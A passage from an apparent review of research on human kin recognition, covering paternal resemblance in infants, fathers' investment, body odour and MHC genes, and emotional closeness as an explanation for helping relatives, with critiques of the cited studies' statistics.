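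In 1995, Christenfeld and Hill compared the success rates for fathers and mothers with chance but not with each other, and only the rate for fathers of one-year-olds was significantly above chance. But one of two nearly equal rates can be significant while the other is not. This almost happened in Brédart and French's data for one-year-olds. The rate for fathers (43%) was clearly above chance, while the rate for mothers (40%) was significant only on a one-sided test, which checks only for results above chance. On the usual two-sided test it would not have been significant (p of about 0.10), and anyone using the 1995 method would have concluded that babies look like their fathers but not their mothers.

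Bressan and Grassi suggest another possible explanation for the 1995 result. Their judges thought infants looked more like women than men, whether or not the adults were the parents, perhaps because women's faces keep more childlike features. A baby may therefore resemble the two women shown beside its mother as well as the mother herself, while its father stands out between two men who look nothing like it. How much he stands out depends on which men are shown, so Bressan and Grassi gave different judges different strangers.

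The evidence suggests that newborns look more like their mothers than their fathers. McLain, Setters and colleagues (2000) found in *Ascription of resemblance of newborns by parents and nonrelatives* that judges could match babies one to three days old to their mothers more easily than to their fathers.

Even when judges did better than chance, the margin was small. They would reach a success rate of 44% by recognising the parent of one baby in six and guessing the rest. Bressan and Grassi's judges saw no likeness between parent and infant in about 18% of cases, and between infant and unrelated adult in about 30%. Suppose a man thinks there is a 5% chance that a baby isn't his. If he sees no likeness, and is as good a judge as these strangers, that chance should rise only to about 8%. He may do better because he knows his own relatives' faces, but a one-year-old's face is still weak evidence.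 Likeness becomes easier to see as children grow. For eight-year-olds, the share of cases in which judges saw no likeness to the parent was below 5%.

### Whether babies gain from looking like their fathers

Christenfeld and Hill considered only babies fathered by their mother's partner. Brédart and French point out that if a baby's face could prove that a man is the father, it could also prove that he isn't. A man who learned that a baby wasn't his might abandon or kill it. They cite Martin Daly and Margo Wilson's estimate that in 1976 American children living with a substitute parent were 65 times as likely to die from abuse as children living with both biological parents. Stepfamilies differ from other families in many ways, but a stepfather, like a man who learned the truth from a baby's face, knows that the child isn't his.

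Suppose that 5% of babies have a father other than their mother's partner, and that men give care in proportion to how confident they are of being the father. If men cannot tell from a baby's face whether they are the father, every baby gets 95% of full care. If they can, 95% of babies get full care and 5% get none. Total care is the same, but losing 5% of a man's care does a baby little harm, while losing all of it could be fatal. Genes that made paternity recognisable from a baby's face would therefore do worse on average, unless men with slight doubts cut their care by much more than those doubts justified.

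More elaborate models also usually favour babies whose looks don't reveal who their father is. The biologist Mark Pagel concluded in 1997 that even a little uncertainty about paternity is enough to select against resemblance between parents and infants. Bressan and Kramer argue that men gain nothing overall from recognisable babies, because across a population a man is as likely to be raising another man's child as to have a child of his own in another man's home. Resemblance would help him avoid raising another man's child, but it would also expose him as the father of a child in another man's home. However, a model that the biologist Rufus Johnstone published in 1997 favoured babies who looked like their fathers.

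Brédart and French also argue that any tendency for babies to look more like their fathers should have grown over time. Once most babies looked like their fathers, a baby who didn't would arouse suspicion, so selection would keep strengthening the likeness. After some three million years the likeness should be obvious, yet even in the 1995 data judges failed to identify the father half the time.

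These arguments explain why babies might not look especially like their fathers, but the photographs don't show that selection has made it harder to tell who a baby's father is. Children inherit genes from both parents, so they would look equally like both even if resemblance had never affected their survival. Babies also have less distinctive faces than adults, which alone could make them hard to match to their parents.

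### What people say about newborns

Families tend to say that a baby looks like its father. In *Whom are newborn babies said to resemble?* (1982), Daly and Wilson analysed videotapes of mothers immediately after birth and questionnaires from parents and relatives on both sides. Both the mothers and the relatives mentioned a likeness to the father far more often than to the mother, especially for sons. Twenty-five parents reported that "everyone" or "many people" had remarked on the likeness to the father, and none reported such agreement about the mother.

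McLain and colleagues asked parents which of them their newborn looked like. Mothers were more likely to name the father, although judges found it easier to match the newborns to their mothers. Fathers showed no such bias. According to Times Higher Education, mothers named the father most often when he was present, which suggests that they said it partly for his benefit, to reassure him or just to be kind.

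Some parents report a resemblance before the child is born. PsyPost's *Almost all unmarried pregnant women say that the fetus resembles the father* describes a survey by Carlota Batres and colleagues of 190 expectant parents, most of them attending a routine ultrasound at 20 weeks. Nearly all the unmarried women said the fetus resembled the father. Batres and colleagues were testing the idea that such remarks help to secure a man's support. An unmarried woman may have more reason to worry about losing that support. But only a fifth of the couples were unmarried, so the result depends on a small number of women.

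People who say a child looks like a parent may sincerely believe it. In 2002 Paola Bressan and Maria Dal Martello showed judges photographs of adults and children and told them, sometimes falsely, whether each pair were parent and child. Bressan and Kramer report that the judges saw more likeness in unrelated pairs they believed to be related than in real parents and children they believed to be unrelated. Other researchers found the same in Japan. In a later experiment, men with children overestimated the likeness between parents and children more than childless men or women did.

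Bressan and Grassi argue that this bias serves a family better than real resemblance would. A man who trusts his partner will see himself in her baby whether or not he is the father, so the baby benefits either way. A slight real resemblance may still help by making the family's remarks about the likeness plausible.

The bias also creates a problem for research on how fathers behave. If believing that two people are related makes them seem more alike, a father's rating of how much his child looks like him may mainly measure how sure he already is that the child is his.

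### Whether likeness changes what fathers do

Experiments with altered photographs avoid that problem, because the participants have no prior beliefs about the children. Researchers blend an adult's face with a child's and ask, for example, how attractive the child is or whether the participant would adopt it. Bressan and Kramer conclude from such studies that both men and women prefer children who look like them. Steven Platek and colleagues reported a stronger effect in men, as one would expect if the response evolved to deal with doubts about paternity. Lisa DeBruine found that resemblance made children more appealing to both sexes. These choices are hypothetical, and nobody knows how far they predict what parents do for their own children.

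Surveys of fathers have mostly relied on the men's own accounts. In 2004 Coren Apicella and Frank Marlowe reported that men said they invested more in their children if they thought the children looked like them or thought their partners were faithful. Other surveys have linked perceived likeness to less violence at home. In *The More Similar, the Healthier*, fathers who saw more of themselves in their children were in better physical health, apparently because they were less anxious. Likeness made no difference to mothers' health.

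The causation in these surveys could easily run the other way. A man who spends every evening with his daughter has more chances to notice that she frowns like him, and she has more chances to pick up the frown from him. A man who is fond of her may enjoy finding likenesses. If he doubts that she is his, he may both see less of himself in her and do less for her, without her face causing either.

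Recording the likeness before the father has had much time with the child can reduce this problem. Binghamton University describes a study by the economists Solomon Polachek and Marlon Tracey of 715 American families in which the baby lived with only the mother. Fathers whose babies looked like them at birth spent on average 2.5 more days a month with their babies than other fathers did, and those babies were healthier a year later. Polachek and Tracey infer that the likeness led fathers to visit more and that the visits improved the babies' health.

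Parents saw the likeness at the hospital, so the following year of visits can't have created it. The father's earlier commitment could still have had an effect, since the data came from interviews with parents, and Batres's survey suggests that people can name a likeness even before birth. A man who had looked forward to the baby, and whose partner wanted him involved, might have been more ready to see the likeness and to visit later. He might also have given more money, which could have improved the baby's health.

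In a 2009 study of about 30 families in Senegalese villages where men often have several wives, Alexandra Alvergne, Charlotte Faurie and Michel Raymond had strangers judge how closely children resembled their fathers in face and smell. They also asked the mothers how much the fathers did for each child. Fathers did more for children who resembled them, and children whose fathers did more were better nourished.

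Strangers' matching of photographs is better evidence than fathers' own ratings, because a father's affection can't influence it. But some of the children may have had a different father, and the husband may have suspected this for reasons other than their looks, such as having been away when the mother conceived. Those children would have looked less like him and received less from him even if he had never compared their faces with his own. In a sample of 30 families, a few such children could account for much of the correlation.

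### Mothers who respond to likeness

If men respond to likeness because they can't be sure of paternity, a child's looks should matter much less to mothers. *A Cross-Cultural Analysis of Brazilian, Russian, and American Families* (Semenova, Figueredo and colleagues, 2025) tested this with online questionnaires from 605 people in Brazil, 302 in Russia and 308 in the United States, most of them students. Participants rated how much they resembled each parent, both overall and in features such as hair, and how much care each parent had given them as children.

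Fathers gave more care to children who resembled them (coefficient 0.39, plausible range 0.28 to 0.50), but so did mothers (0.21, range 0.05 to 0.37). Semenova and colleagues conclude that doubts about paternity can't be the whole explanation.

They also report that mothers and maternal grandparents did less for children who looked like the father, with coefficients of −0.18 and −0.46. This is probably a misreading of their own model. Fathers are its baseline, so the figures for other relatives should show how much their response differs from the fathers' response. If so, mothers' care also rose with the child's likeness to the father, by 0.39 − 0.18 = 0.21, and the grandparents' help hardly changed (0.39 − 0.46 = −0.07). By the same reasoning, the mothers' response to children who looked like them would be 0.32, not 0.21, because the baseline for likeness to the mother is 0.11. That would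 be almost as strong as the fathers' response. (The range printed for the grandparents, −0.33 to −0.03, doesn't contain −0.46 and seems to have been copied from the figure for mothers.)

Semenova and colleagues propose that a mother responds to likeness because some children are genetically closer to her than others, since couples tend to be genetically alike and genes shuffle when they pass to children. Shuffling can explain differences between grandchildren, who may inherit more from one grandparent than another, but not between a mother's own children, because each gets half her genes. A child could be slightly closer to her if the father passed on gene variants she also carries, but such differences are probably too small to matter much.

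Each student reported both the likeness and the care on the questionnaire. A simpler explanation is that students who felt close to a parent may have remembered more kindness and seen more of themselves in that parent. This would affect the results for mothers and fathers alike. It could also explain why the pattern differs from the one in *The More Similar, the Healthier*, where parents rated the likeness and only fathers' health was linked to it.

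Parents may also respond to a child's likeness to them without taking it as a sign of kinship. In *Parent-Child Physical Resemblance as Cues of Man's Paternity*, fathers respond to likeness in personality, interests and mannerisms as well as looks. People often get on better with those who are like them, and a parent who loves football may have more fun with a child who loves it too.

### Fathers' sexual aversion to their daughters

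If likeness raises a father's kinship index for his daughter, men who see more likeness should be both more generous to their daughters and more averse to sex with them. Generosity alone would be weaker evidence, because a man might be generous to a daughter who looks like him for many reasons, few of which would also increase his sexual aversion to her.

Billingsley, Antfolk and colleagues (2018), in *Cues to paternity*, studied two possible cues, a daughter's likeness to her father and his belief that his partner had been faithful. Earlier studies had linked both to how much men do for their children. They tested the cues in 390 fathers from a population-based sample in Finland and 700 people from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They found strong support for faithfulness as a cue to paternity when they included sexual aversion, but much weaker support for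 likeness. They suggest that likeness may make men more generous for reasons unrelated to kinship.

This makes sense if men rely on the better evidence. *Blue Eyes Help Men Reduce the Cost of Cuckoldry* cites a survey of published estimates in which the median rate of mistaken paternity is below 2% among men who are confident of being the father and about 30% among men who aren't. Some of the doubters may have had good evidence and sought a paternity test because of it. Still, a man's doubts seem to be far more informative than a baby's face. Bressan and Kramer had similarly predicted, from their argument about anonymous babies, that men would watch closely for signs that a child might not be theirs and, if they found none, treat it as their own.

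However, the result for faithfulness doesn't show that fathers have an unconscious kinship index. A man who believes his partner was faithful also believes the girl is his daughter, and he knows that sex with a daughter is taboo. This conscious belief and the taboo could produce his aversion without any unconscious estimate of kinship.

Men whose partners conceived with donated sperm could help to separate cues from beliefs, as step-siblings and adopted siblings did in the 2007 study. These men know that they aren't the genetic fathers, though their partners may have been faithful. If a partner's faithfulness affects the index directly, they should be as averse to sex with their daughters as genetic fathers are. If it affects the index only through a man's beliefs about paternity, they should be less averse, unless living with the girl from birth is itself a cue.

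## Body odour and immune genes

People might use smell to recognise relatives they didn't grow up with, such as a father's child in another household. Ground squirrels seem to recognise unfamiliar sisters this way, and Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides allowed that odour might contribute to the kinship index in humans. This would require that relatives smell alike, that people can detect the likeness, and that the likeness changes how they treat each other. Researchers have hardly tested the last of these.

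### How immune genes could affect smell

Researchers most often suspect genes in the major histocompatibility complex (MHC), also called HLA in humans, of making relatives smell alike. Havlíček, Winternitz and Roberts (2020), in *MHC-associated odour preferences and human mate choice*, explain that these genes produce molecules that hold fragments of protein on the surface of cells, where the immune system can inspect them to find infected cells. The MHC includes the most variable genes in the human genome, and one of them, HLA-B, has hundreds of variants.

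The genes lie close together, so a child usually inherits each parent's variants as a single block. A parent and child therefore always share a block. Full siblings share both blocks a quarter of the time, one block half the time and neither in the remaining quarter. Half-siblings share a block half the time.

Unrelated people also share blocks by chance, especially in small populations. *Paternally inherited HLA alleles are associated with women's choice of male odor* (Jacob, McClintock and colleagues, 2002) studied an isolated community with only 67 different blocks. If all 67 were equally common, two unrelated members would have about a 6% chance of sharing at least one. Suppose that one in ten of the unfamiliar people a woman meets is her half-sibling, and that she can smell a shared block perfectly. Only about half of the people who share a block with her would be half-siblings, so the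 expected relatedness of someone who shares a block would be about 0.125, the same as for a first cousin. She would also miss the nearly half of her half-siblings who share no block with her. Even perfect detection of shared MHC blocks would therefore be only a moderately good guide to kinship.

It isn't clear how MHC genes would change a person's smell. Bressan and Kramer write that MHC molecules might enter sweat, saliva or urine, or might alter the mixture of microbes on the skin, whose waste products we smell. Havlíček and colleagues think most evidence favours the protein fragments that MHC molecules carry. Mice can detect these fragments, and sticklebacks prefer water containing fragments unlike their own. In the only human study of this mechanism, researchers added two such fragments to samples of body odour, and people preferred the samples with fragments that matched their own MHC.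 But the fragments don't evaporate and are much larger than the molecules people usually smell, and nobody has shown that human armpits normally contain them.

### Picking out a familiar smell

Researchers usually collect body odour by asking people to sleep in a plain cotton T-shirt. Relatives then sniff several shirts and try to pick out the one their family member wore. Porter and Moore (1981), in *Human kin recognition by olfactory cues*, found that mothers and siblings could identify a child's shirt, and that parents could tell apart the shirts of two of their own children.

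Mothers learn their newborn's smell quickly. Russell, Mendelson and Peeke (1982) found in *Mothers' identification of their infant's odors* that mothers could recognise their baby's smell six hours after birth, after a single exposure to the baby, while fathers could not. In *Mothers' recognition of their newborns by olfactory cues* (1987), 90% of women succeeded after spending ten minutes to an hour with their baby, and all succeeded after more than an hour. The 1987 study had excluded women with an obviously poor sense of smell.

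The results are less impressive when mothers have more shirts to choose from. Schäfer, Sorokowska and colleagues (2020), in *Body odours as a chemosignal in the mother–child relationship*, tested 164 mothers in Dresden with 226 of their children, aged from birth to 18. The children washed with odourless gel and slept in the shirts, which the researchers then froze. For each child, the mother smelled six shirts and chose the one she thought was her child's. Besides the child's own shirt, there was one unworn shirt and four worn by unfamiliar children of the same sex. Two of these four children were in her child's age group and two weren't, and in each pair one shared MHC variants with the mother and the other didn't. A mother who guessed would pick any given shirt 16.7% of the time.

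| Shirt | Share of choices |
|---|---|
| Her own child's | 35.2% |
| Child of the same age group, MHC similar to hers | 14.5% |
| Child of the same age group, MHC dissimilar | 16.1% |
| Child of another age group, MHC similar | 7.9% |
| Child of another age group, MHC dissimilar | 10.1% |
| Unworn shirt | 16.2% |

Mothers chose correctly about twice as often as they would have by guessing. They would reach this rate if they recognised their child's smell in two cases out of nine and guessed in the rest. They did worst with children aged 9 to 13, choosing correctly 26% of the time, against 35% to 41% for the other age groups. Schäfer and colleagues attribute this to hormones giving the child a smell the mother doesn't know yet. But only 44 children were that age, so the lower rate could be due to chance.

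Mothers also rated the shirt they had chosen as more pleasant than the others, even when they had chosen wrongly. Beliefs about kinship seem to affect how people judge smells, as they affect how people judge faces.

### Familiarity or relatedness

A mother who picks out her baby's shirt by smell may simply remember it. *Postpartum factors related to mother's recognition of newborn infant odours* reports that new mothers were no better than other women at learning the smell of an unfamiliar infant, and no better at learning infants' smells than other smells. This suggests that mothers recognise their babies through ordinary learning, which would work as well for an adopted baby.

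The same problem affects most tests on other relatives. In *Recognition of kin through characteristic body odors*, Porter, Balogh and colleagues (1986) gave people a choice of two garments, so guessing would be right half the time. Fathers, grandmothers and aunts reliably identified a newborn relative's garment, and adults identified the garment of a sibling they hadn't seen for 1 to 30 months. Adults could have remembered a sibling's smell for that long, and a grandmother might need only a few minutes with the baby to learn its smell. Porter and colleagues think that people may both learn relatives' smells and notice a family likeness in them.

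To show that people detect relatedness itself, an experiment has to use smells that are new to them. Schäfer's study did this by using the smells of unfamiliar children. If mothers had used the MHC to identify their own child, they should have mistaken MHC-similar children for their own more often than dissimilar ones. Instead, they chose the similar children slightly less often (22% of all choices against 26%). However, the study counted a child as similar if it shared even one variant with the mother across two of the MHC genes, while her own child always shares at least two. Mothers might respond only to a closer match.

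Schäfer and colleagues report that MHC similarity affected how much mothers liked a smell. The smell of the similar child of the same age ranked second in pleasantness, and the difference between it and the smell of the mother's own child was just short of significant (p = 0.068). This is weak evidence, because testing the effect of similarity requires comparing similar children with dissimilar ones. Among the shirts that mothers hadn't chosen, those of their own child and of the similar child of the same age scored higher than the rest (p = 0.042), but this was one of many comparisons.

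The best evidence that relatives smell alike comes from asking strangers to match family members by smell. In *Odor signatures and kin recognition* (1985), strangers matched mothers with their offspring more often than chance, but couldn't reliably match husbands with wives. Couples usually share food, soap and a home, so a shared household can't easily explain the result. However, a husband and wife differ in sex, which may make their smells harder to match than those of a mother and daughter. The study shows that smell carries information about kinship, but not that people use it to recognise their own relatives.

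Weisfeld, Czilli and colleagues came closer to testing that in *Possible olfaction-based mechanisms in human kin recognition and inbreeding avoidance* (2003). In their first study, 22 adults identified acquaintances by smell as accurately as relatives, which suggests they had learned the smells. But they often confused one relative with another, as one would expect if relatives smell alike. In the second study, 18 mothers could identify their biological children but not their stepchildren, and 37 children could identify full siblings but not half-siblings or step-siblings.

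Weisfeld and colleagues take the second study as evidence of matching by likeness. Familiarity is still a possible explanation, because children in blended families often divide their time between two homes and may have met their half-siblings and step-siblings late. The result for half-siblings also doesn't fit how people treat them. Sznycer and colleagues found that people were as willing to help a younger maternal half-sibling as a younger full sibling, so if people can smell the difference, it doesn't seem to affect how willing they are to help.

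### Aversion between particular relatives

In their third study, Weisfeld and colleagues gave members of American families a choice between a relative's smell and an unfamiliar person's. They found aversion to each other's smell only between fathers and daughters and between brothers and sisters. Children recognised the smell of opposite-sex siblings but not same-sex siblings. The researchers suggested that smell may help produce the Westermarck effect.

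*Olfactory sexual inhibition and the westermarck effect* (2000) had already argued that the effect works through smell. It proposed that the aversion forms in an early sensitive period and attaches to the person as much as to the scent. This second claim makes the idea hard to refute, since people would remain averse to a sibling they could no longer smell.

The absence of aversion between mothers and sons is hard to explain with the kinship index. Mothers are surer than fathers that a child is theirs and lose more by inbreeding, so their aversion should be at least as strong as fathers'. The choice between two smells also can't show whether people dislike a relative's smell or like new ones.

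Ferdenzi, Schaal and Roberts (2010), in *Family Scents*, avoided this problem by having nine British families rate each smell separately. They expected parents and opposite-sex children to dislike each other's smell once the children reached puberty, but found no such change. Mothers could recognise their children's smell, but fathers did no better than chance, and neither did children trying to recognise their mothers and siblings. Only five of the 18 children were girls, so the study provided little evidence about fathers and daughters. In an exploratory comparison, girls rated their father's smell as less pleasant than boys did, but girls and boys didn't differ in their ratings of an unfamiliar man's smell, which gives Weisfeld some support.

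Schäfer and colleagues found partial support for an aversion between mothers and sons. Among boys aged 9 to 13, mothers liked their own son's smell less the more testosterone he had (a correlation of −0.53, p = 0.050), but testosterone made no difference to how much they liked the smell of unfamiliar boys. The link didn't appear with older sons, even though avoiding inbreeding matters more at that age. These results come from small groups and are inconsistent about which relatives are averse to each other, so they don't establish an aversion to relatives' smells.

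### Wedekind's shirts and Jacob's

In the most famous experiment on the MHC and smell, published in 1995, the Swiss biologist Claus Wedekind and colleagues asked women to smell T-shirts worn by male strangers. According to Themantic Education, a teaching website, each woman smelled three shirts from men whose MHC was similar to hers and three from men whose MHC was dissimilar, if possible in the second week of her menstrual cycle. Women who weren't taking the contraceptive pill preferred the smell of men with dissimilar MHC, while women on the pill preferred the smell of men with similar MHC.

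One reading is that women avoid the smell of possible relatives when choosing a mate. The pill imitates the hormones of pregnancy, when a woman might gain more from being near relatives who could help her. But dissimilar parents also have children with more varied immune genes, so this preference could benefit women even if it had nothing to do with kinship. The effect was weaker in a second study by Wedekind's group in 1997. Jacob and colleagues report that study's correlation between MHC similarity and pleasantness as −0.15, which wasn't significant even on a one-sided test (p = 0.07).

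Jacob and colleagues found nearly the opposite. They asked 49 unmarried women from the isolated community to smell shirts worn for two nights by six men from outside it. The women didn't know what the smells were, and only 19% linked them to anything human. Each woman picked the smell she would choose if she had to smell it all the time, and the one she would reject. On average, the man whose smell she chose had 2.3 of ten possible matches with her MHC variants, and the man whose smell she rejected had 1.5.

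The difference came entirely from variants the women had inherited from their fathers. Preferred men had 1.39 matches with these on average, and rejected men had 0.55. For variants inherited from mothers, the figures were 0.90 and 0.94. Variants that a woman's father carried but hadn't passed on to her made no difference, although she had grown up with his smell. This suggests that people compare a smell with their own genes and not with their family's smell. Mice seem to use their family's smell instead. Park and colleagues describe an experiment in which mice raised by foster parents preferred mates whose MHC differed from the foster parents'.

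Bressan and Kramer suggest that responding to a father's variants could help people recognise relatives on his side, whom the other cues often miss. Female baboons groom and aid their paternal half-sisters more than unrelated females, which shows that such recognition can be useful. If the women in Jacob's study were responding to kinship, however, they liked men who smelled slightly like kin. Jacob and colleagues reconcile this with Wedekind's result by proposing that people prefer a middling number of matches, and point out that choosing a smell to live with differs from rating its pleasantness. Unless researchers predict in advance which preference each question should produce, kinship could explain either result.

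The statistics also make Jacob's result look stronger than it is. All the women smelled the same six men, so one man's unusual smell could affect many of the choices. The women weren't independent either, since they came from a small community and some had identical variants at all five genes studied. A study with different men might not find the same preference.

A recent experiment also found a preference for similarity, though in a different set of genes. In *Female-mediated selective sperm activation may remodel major histocompatibility complex-based mate choice decisions* (Jokiniemi, Turunen and colleagues, 2025), ten Finnish women rated the smells of 11 men. They preferred the smells of men whose MHC variants were similar to their own, but only when the researchers counted the less variable "non-classical" MHC genes as well as the classical ones that most earlier studies had used.

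### Pooled results and studies of couples

Studies have found results in both directions, so their average is more informative than any one of them. *Patterns of MHC-dependent mate selection in humans and nonhuman primates*, a 2017 meta-analysis, found no consistent preference for partners with dissimilar MHC genes, but it did find a moderate preference for the smells and faces of people whose two sets of MHC variants differed from each other. The second preference can't be a response to kinship, because a man's MHC diversity is the same whether the woman smelling his shirt is his sister or a stranger.

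Havlíček and colleagues updated the analysis with newer studies. In the table, a negative correlation means that people preferred, chose or were happier with partners whose MHC was less like their own. Biologists usually call a correlation of 0.1 small.

| What the studies measured | Studies | Pooled correlation with MHC similarity | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odour preference | 10 | −0.02 | −0.06 to 0.02 |
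| Mate choice, using genome-wide data | 6 | −0.03 | −0.07 to 0.01 |
| Sexual satisfaction in couples | 3 | −0.08 | −0.18 to 0.02 |
| All of these plus earlier mate-choice studies | 26 | 0.01 | −0.05 to 0.07 |

None of the averages differs significantly from zero, and the range for odour preference excludes even a small average effect. Leaving out women on the pill made almost no difference. Swiss participants did prefer dissimilar smells (−0.31), but that result came from only three estimates, barely reached significance (p = 0.048) and was one of many subgroup comparisons. The studies of sexual satisfaction showed signs of publication bias, with the first and smallest reporting a much stronger effect than later ones.

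People tend to marry within their own ethnic group, whose members share MHC variants as well as other genetic variants. Studies of couples therefore need genome-wide data, so that researchers can compare the MHC with the rest of the genome and tell whether couples are unusual in their immune genes in particular. Chaix, Cao and Donnelly (2008), in *Is Mate Choice in Humans MHC-Dependent?*, made this comparison in African and European American couples and found no significant pattern in the African couples. According to *Genetic variation in the odorant receptors family 13 and the mhc loci*, studies have found couples with unusually dissimilar MHC genes among European Americans in Utah and among the Hutterites, a closed religious community, but not among Dutch, Swedish, Uruguayan or South American indigenous couples.

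The Utah result is doubtful. *Absence of Evidence for MHC–Dependent Mate Selection within HapMap Populations* examined the same public collection of genomes and found no evidence that mate choice depended on MHC genes. Qiao, Powell and Evans (2018) tested a much larger group of American couples in *MHC-Dependent Mate Selection within 872 Spousal Pairs of European Ancestry*. Their study unusually strongly influenced the pooled estimate for genome-wide data, but Havlíček and colleagues got almost the same estimate when they left it out.

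The Hutterite result would make sense if people avoid only partners with a very similar MHC, a possibility Havlíček and colleagues raise for humans in general. In a large population almost any stranger is dissimilar enough, so people would show no preference even if they would reject someone who smelled like a sibling. In a small community, potential partners often share many MHC variants. The one study of small-scale societies, which looked at South American groups, could have detected only very strong avoidance, and some of those groups encourage marriage between cousins.

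The pooled results therefore count against a general preference for dissimilar partners, but they provide much less evidence about kin recognition, because very few of the odour experiments involved people smelling a relative they had never met.

### What would settle the question

If odour contributes to the kinship index, relatives who smell more alike should help each other more and be more averse to sex with each other when the other cues are equal. Bressan and Kramer cite preliminary findings that fathers feel closer to children whose smell they can recognise, and that mothers punish such children less. In Senegal, fathers did more for children whom strangers judged to smell like them. As with facial likeness, close contact could produce these links, since parents who spend more time with a child learn its smell better. None of these studies measured how many years people had lived together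 or whether they had seen their mother care for the other as a newborn, so they can't show that smell has an effect beyond those cues.

A decisive experiment would use relatives who have never met, such as half-siblings conceived with sperm from the same donor. Participants would smell shirts worn by an unknown half-sibling and by strangers of the same age, sex and ancestry, without knowing that any relative was among them. As in DeBruine's 2005 experiment with faces, they would rate how much they would trust each person and how sexually appealing they found the smell, because kinship should increase trust and reduce sexual appeal. Genome data from everyone would show whether the MHC or another part of the genome was responsible for any effect. If people could pick the half-sibling's shirt from a pair 55% of the time, the researchers would need about 800 participants to detect this reliably.

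Full siblings provide an easier test of the MHC's role. By chance, a quarter of them share both MHC blocks and a quarter share neither, although they have the same parents and usually the same home. If the MHC affects the kinship index through smell, siblings who share both blocks should be more generous to each other and more averse to incest than siblings who share neither. Differences in upbringing couldn't produce this result. A null result would be harder to interpret, because in the 2007 model a strong cue, such as seeing one's mother nurse the baby, can make weaker cues irrelevant. Researchers would therefore need to study mainly younger siblings who had spent part of their childhood apart from the older one.

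## Emotional closeness and relatedness as explanations of helping kin

Someone who helps a sibling would probably say they did it out of love, not because they had estimated how closely the two are related. Nobody can observe the kinship index, but people can report emotional closeness, usually by rating how close they feel to someone. Psychologists disagree about whether this feeling explains why people help their relatives or only accompanies the help.

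### Three explanations

On the relatedness account, held by Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides, the mind estimates how closely related someone is, and people help accordingly. Ackerman, Kenrick and Schaller (2007) argue in *Is friendship akin to kinship?* that signs of kinship should affect a person's "welfare-tradeoff ratio", which sets how much of a reward they will give up to benefit someone else.

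According to the closeness account, people help those they feel close to, and relatives benefit because people usually feel close to them. This is compatible with Hamilton's rule, because if the people our ancestors felt closest to were mostly relatives, a tendency to help anyone they felt close to could have spread without anyone estimating relatedness.

On the combined account, the estimate of relatedness makes people feel close, and the feeling makes them help.

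If someone feels equally close to a sister and a friend, the relatedness account predicts more help for the sister, while the closeness and combined accounts predict equal help. Of those two, only the combined account requires that cues to kinship produce closeness.

There is some evidence that they do. Gyuris and colleagues describe a study of a polygynous Mormon community, where children grew up with both full siblings and paternal half-siblings and adults expected them to make no distinction between the two. As adults, they felt closer to their full siblings, attended more of their birthdays and weddings, and helped them more. But children of the same mother may simply have spent more time together. The Finnish survey by Tanskanen and colleagues also linked both sibling cues to closeness and help.

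### What mediation analysis can show

Researchers usually compare these accounts with mediation analysis, which divides the effect of relatedness on helping into a direct effect and an effect through emotional closeness.

Suppose people would give up $40 for a sibling and $24 for a cousin, a total effect of $16. They rate siblings two points closer than cousins on a ten-point scale. Among equally related people, they give up $5 more for each extra point of closeness. The effect through closeness is then 2 × $5 = $10. The remaining $6 is the direct effect, the extra amount they would give up for a sibling over an equally close cousin.

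A direct effect is not reliable evidence for the relatedness account, nor is the lack of one reliable evidence for the combined account. Suppose the index increases both closeness and help, but closeness has no effect on help. People with a high index for a particular sibling would feel closer to that sibling and also help more, so closeness would predict help, and the analysis would wrongly show an effect of closeness.

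The opposite mistake can happen when the ratings are imprecise. Suppose the combined account is exactly right, each point of true closeness adds $5, and siblings are two points closer, so closeness produces the whole difference of $10. If 30% of the variation in ratings among equally related people is noise, the estimated effect of each point will be only $3.50. Closeness will then seem to explain only $7 of the difference, and the remaining $3 will be mistaken for a direct effect.

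Simple correlations are even less informative. In *Blood is thicker than water* (2003), Neyer and Lang studied the personal networks of 1,365 people. Relatedness correlated at 0.50 with closeness but only at 0.13 with social support. A modest correlation of about 0.26 between closeness and support (0.13 ÷ 0.50) would therefore be enough for closeness to account for the whole link between relatedness and support.

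### Choosing whom to save

In *Emotional Closeness as a Mediator of the Effect of Genetic Relatedness* (2001), Josephine Korchmaros and David Kenny asked college students which of their family members they would be most likely to help in a life-threatening situation. The students favoured genetically closer relatives, and emotional closeness partly explained why.

Korchmaros and Kenny published a further study in 2006. *Going That Extra Mile* (Pollet, Roberts and Dunbar, 2013) explains that in both studies the researchers converted kinship categories, such as sibling or cousin, into degrees of relatedness. Any direct effect of relatedness could therefore come from something else that differs between the categories. Pollet and colleagues mention perceived obligation, which varies with relatedness and affects how much people help kin. A student might save her brother before a cousin she feels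 equally close to because her parents would expect it.

The 2001 experiment also let students choose only among relatives, so it could test whether closeness explained why they preferred a sister to a cousin, but not whether they would prefer a sister to an equally close friend.

### Oneness

Daniel Batson argued from dozens of experiments that empathic concern, meaning feelings such as compassion and tenderness, leads people to help selflessly. In 1997, the social psychologist Robert Cialdini, Brown and colleagues replied in *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship* that people help because of a sense of shared identity, which they called oneness. They proposed that people see part of themselves in those they are close to, so helping them isn't selfless.

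They suggested that oneness could arise in two ways. Taking another person's perspective might blur the line between self and other, or cues such as kinship, friendship and familiarity might produce oneness because they signal shared genes. The second possibility is close to the combined account.

In the first of three studies, 90 students each described a near stranger, an acquaintance, a good friend or their closest family member of the same sex. They imagined that this person had just been evicted, then chose one of seven offers of help, from nothing to a rent-free home. The researchers scored each choice by how large a sacrifice other students had rated it to be for the helper. To measure oneness, they asked participants to choose among pairs of increasingly overlapping circles and to rate how readily they would use the word "we".

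Help correlated at 0.76 with oneness and at 0.45 with empathic concern. Each extra point of empathic concern initially went with 0.90 more points of help. This fell to 0.62 after the researchers controlled for distress and sadness, and to a non-significant 0.11 after they controlled for oneness. Oneness alone accounted for 30% of the variation in help, and empathic concern alone for less than 0.5%. The pattern was the same in the other two studies, of 74 and 263 students, for requests ranging from help with a phone call to care for the children of someone who had died.

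The studies also compared friends with relatives, although this wasn't their main purpose. The table gives the average scores. The maximum help score was 7.7 for the phone call, 8.3 for the eviction and 9.2 for the orphaned children. Oneness was scored from 1 to 7.

| Situation | Help to friend | Help to relative | Oneness with friend | Oneness with relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eviction, first study | 6.63 | 6.89 | 4.52 | 4.57 |
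| Orphaned children, second study | 7.96 | 9.01 | 5.24 | 5.16 |
| Phone call, third study | 1.54 | 1.55 | 4.43 | 4.66 |
| Eviction, third study | 5.88 | 6.95 | 5.00 | 5.66 |
| Orphaned children, third study | 8.23 | 8.83 | 4.48 | 4.80 |

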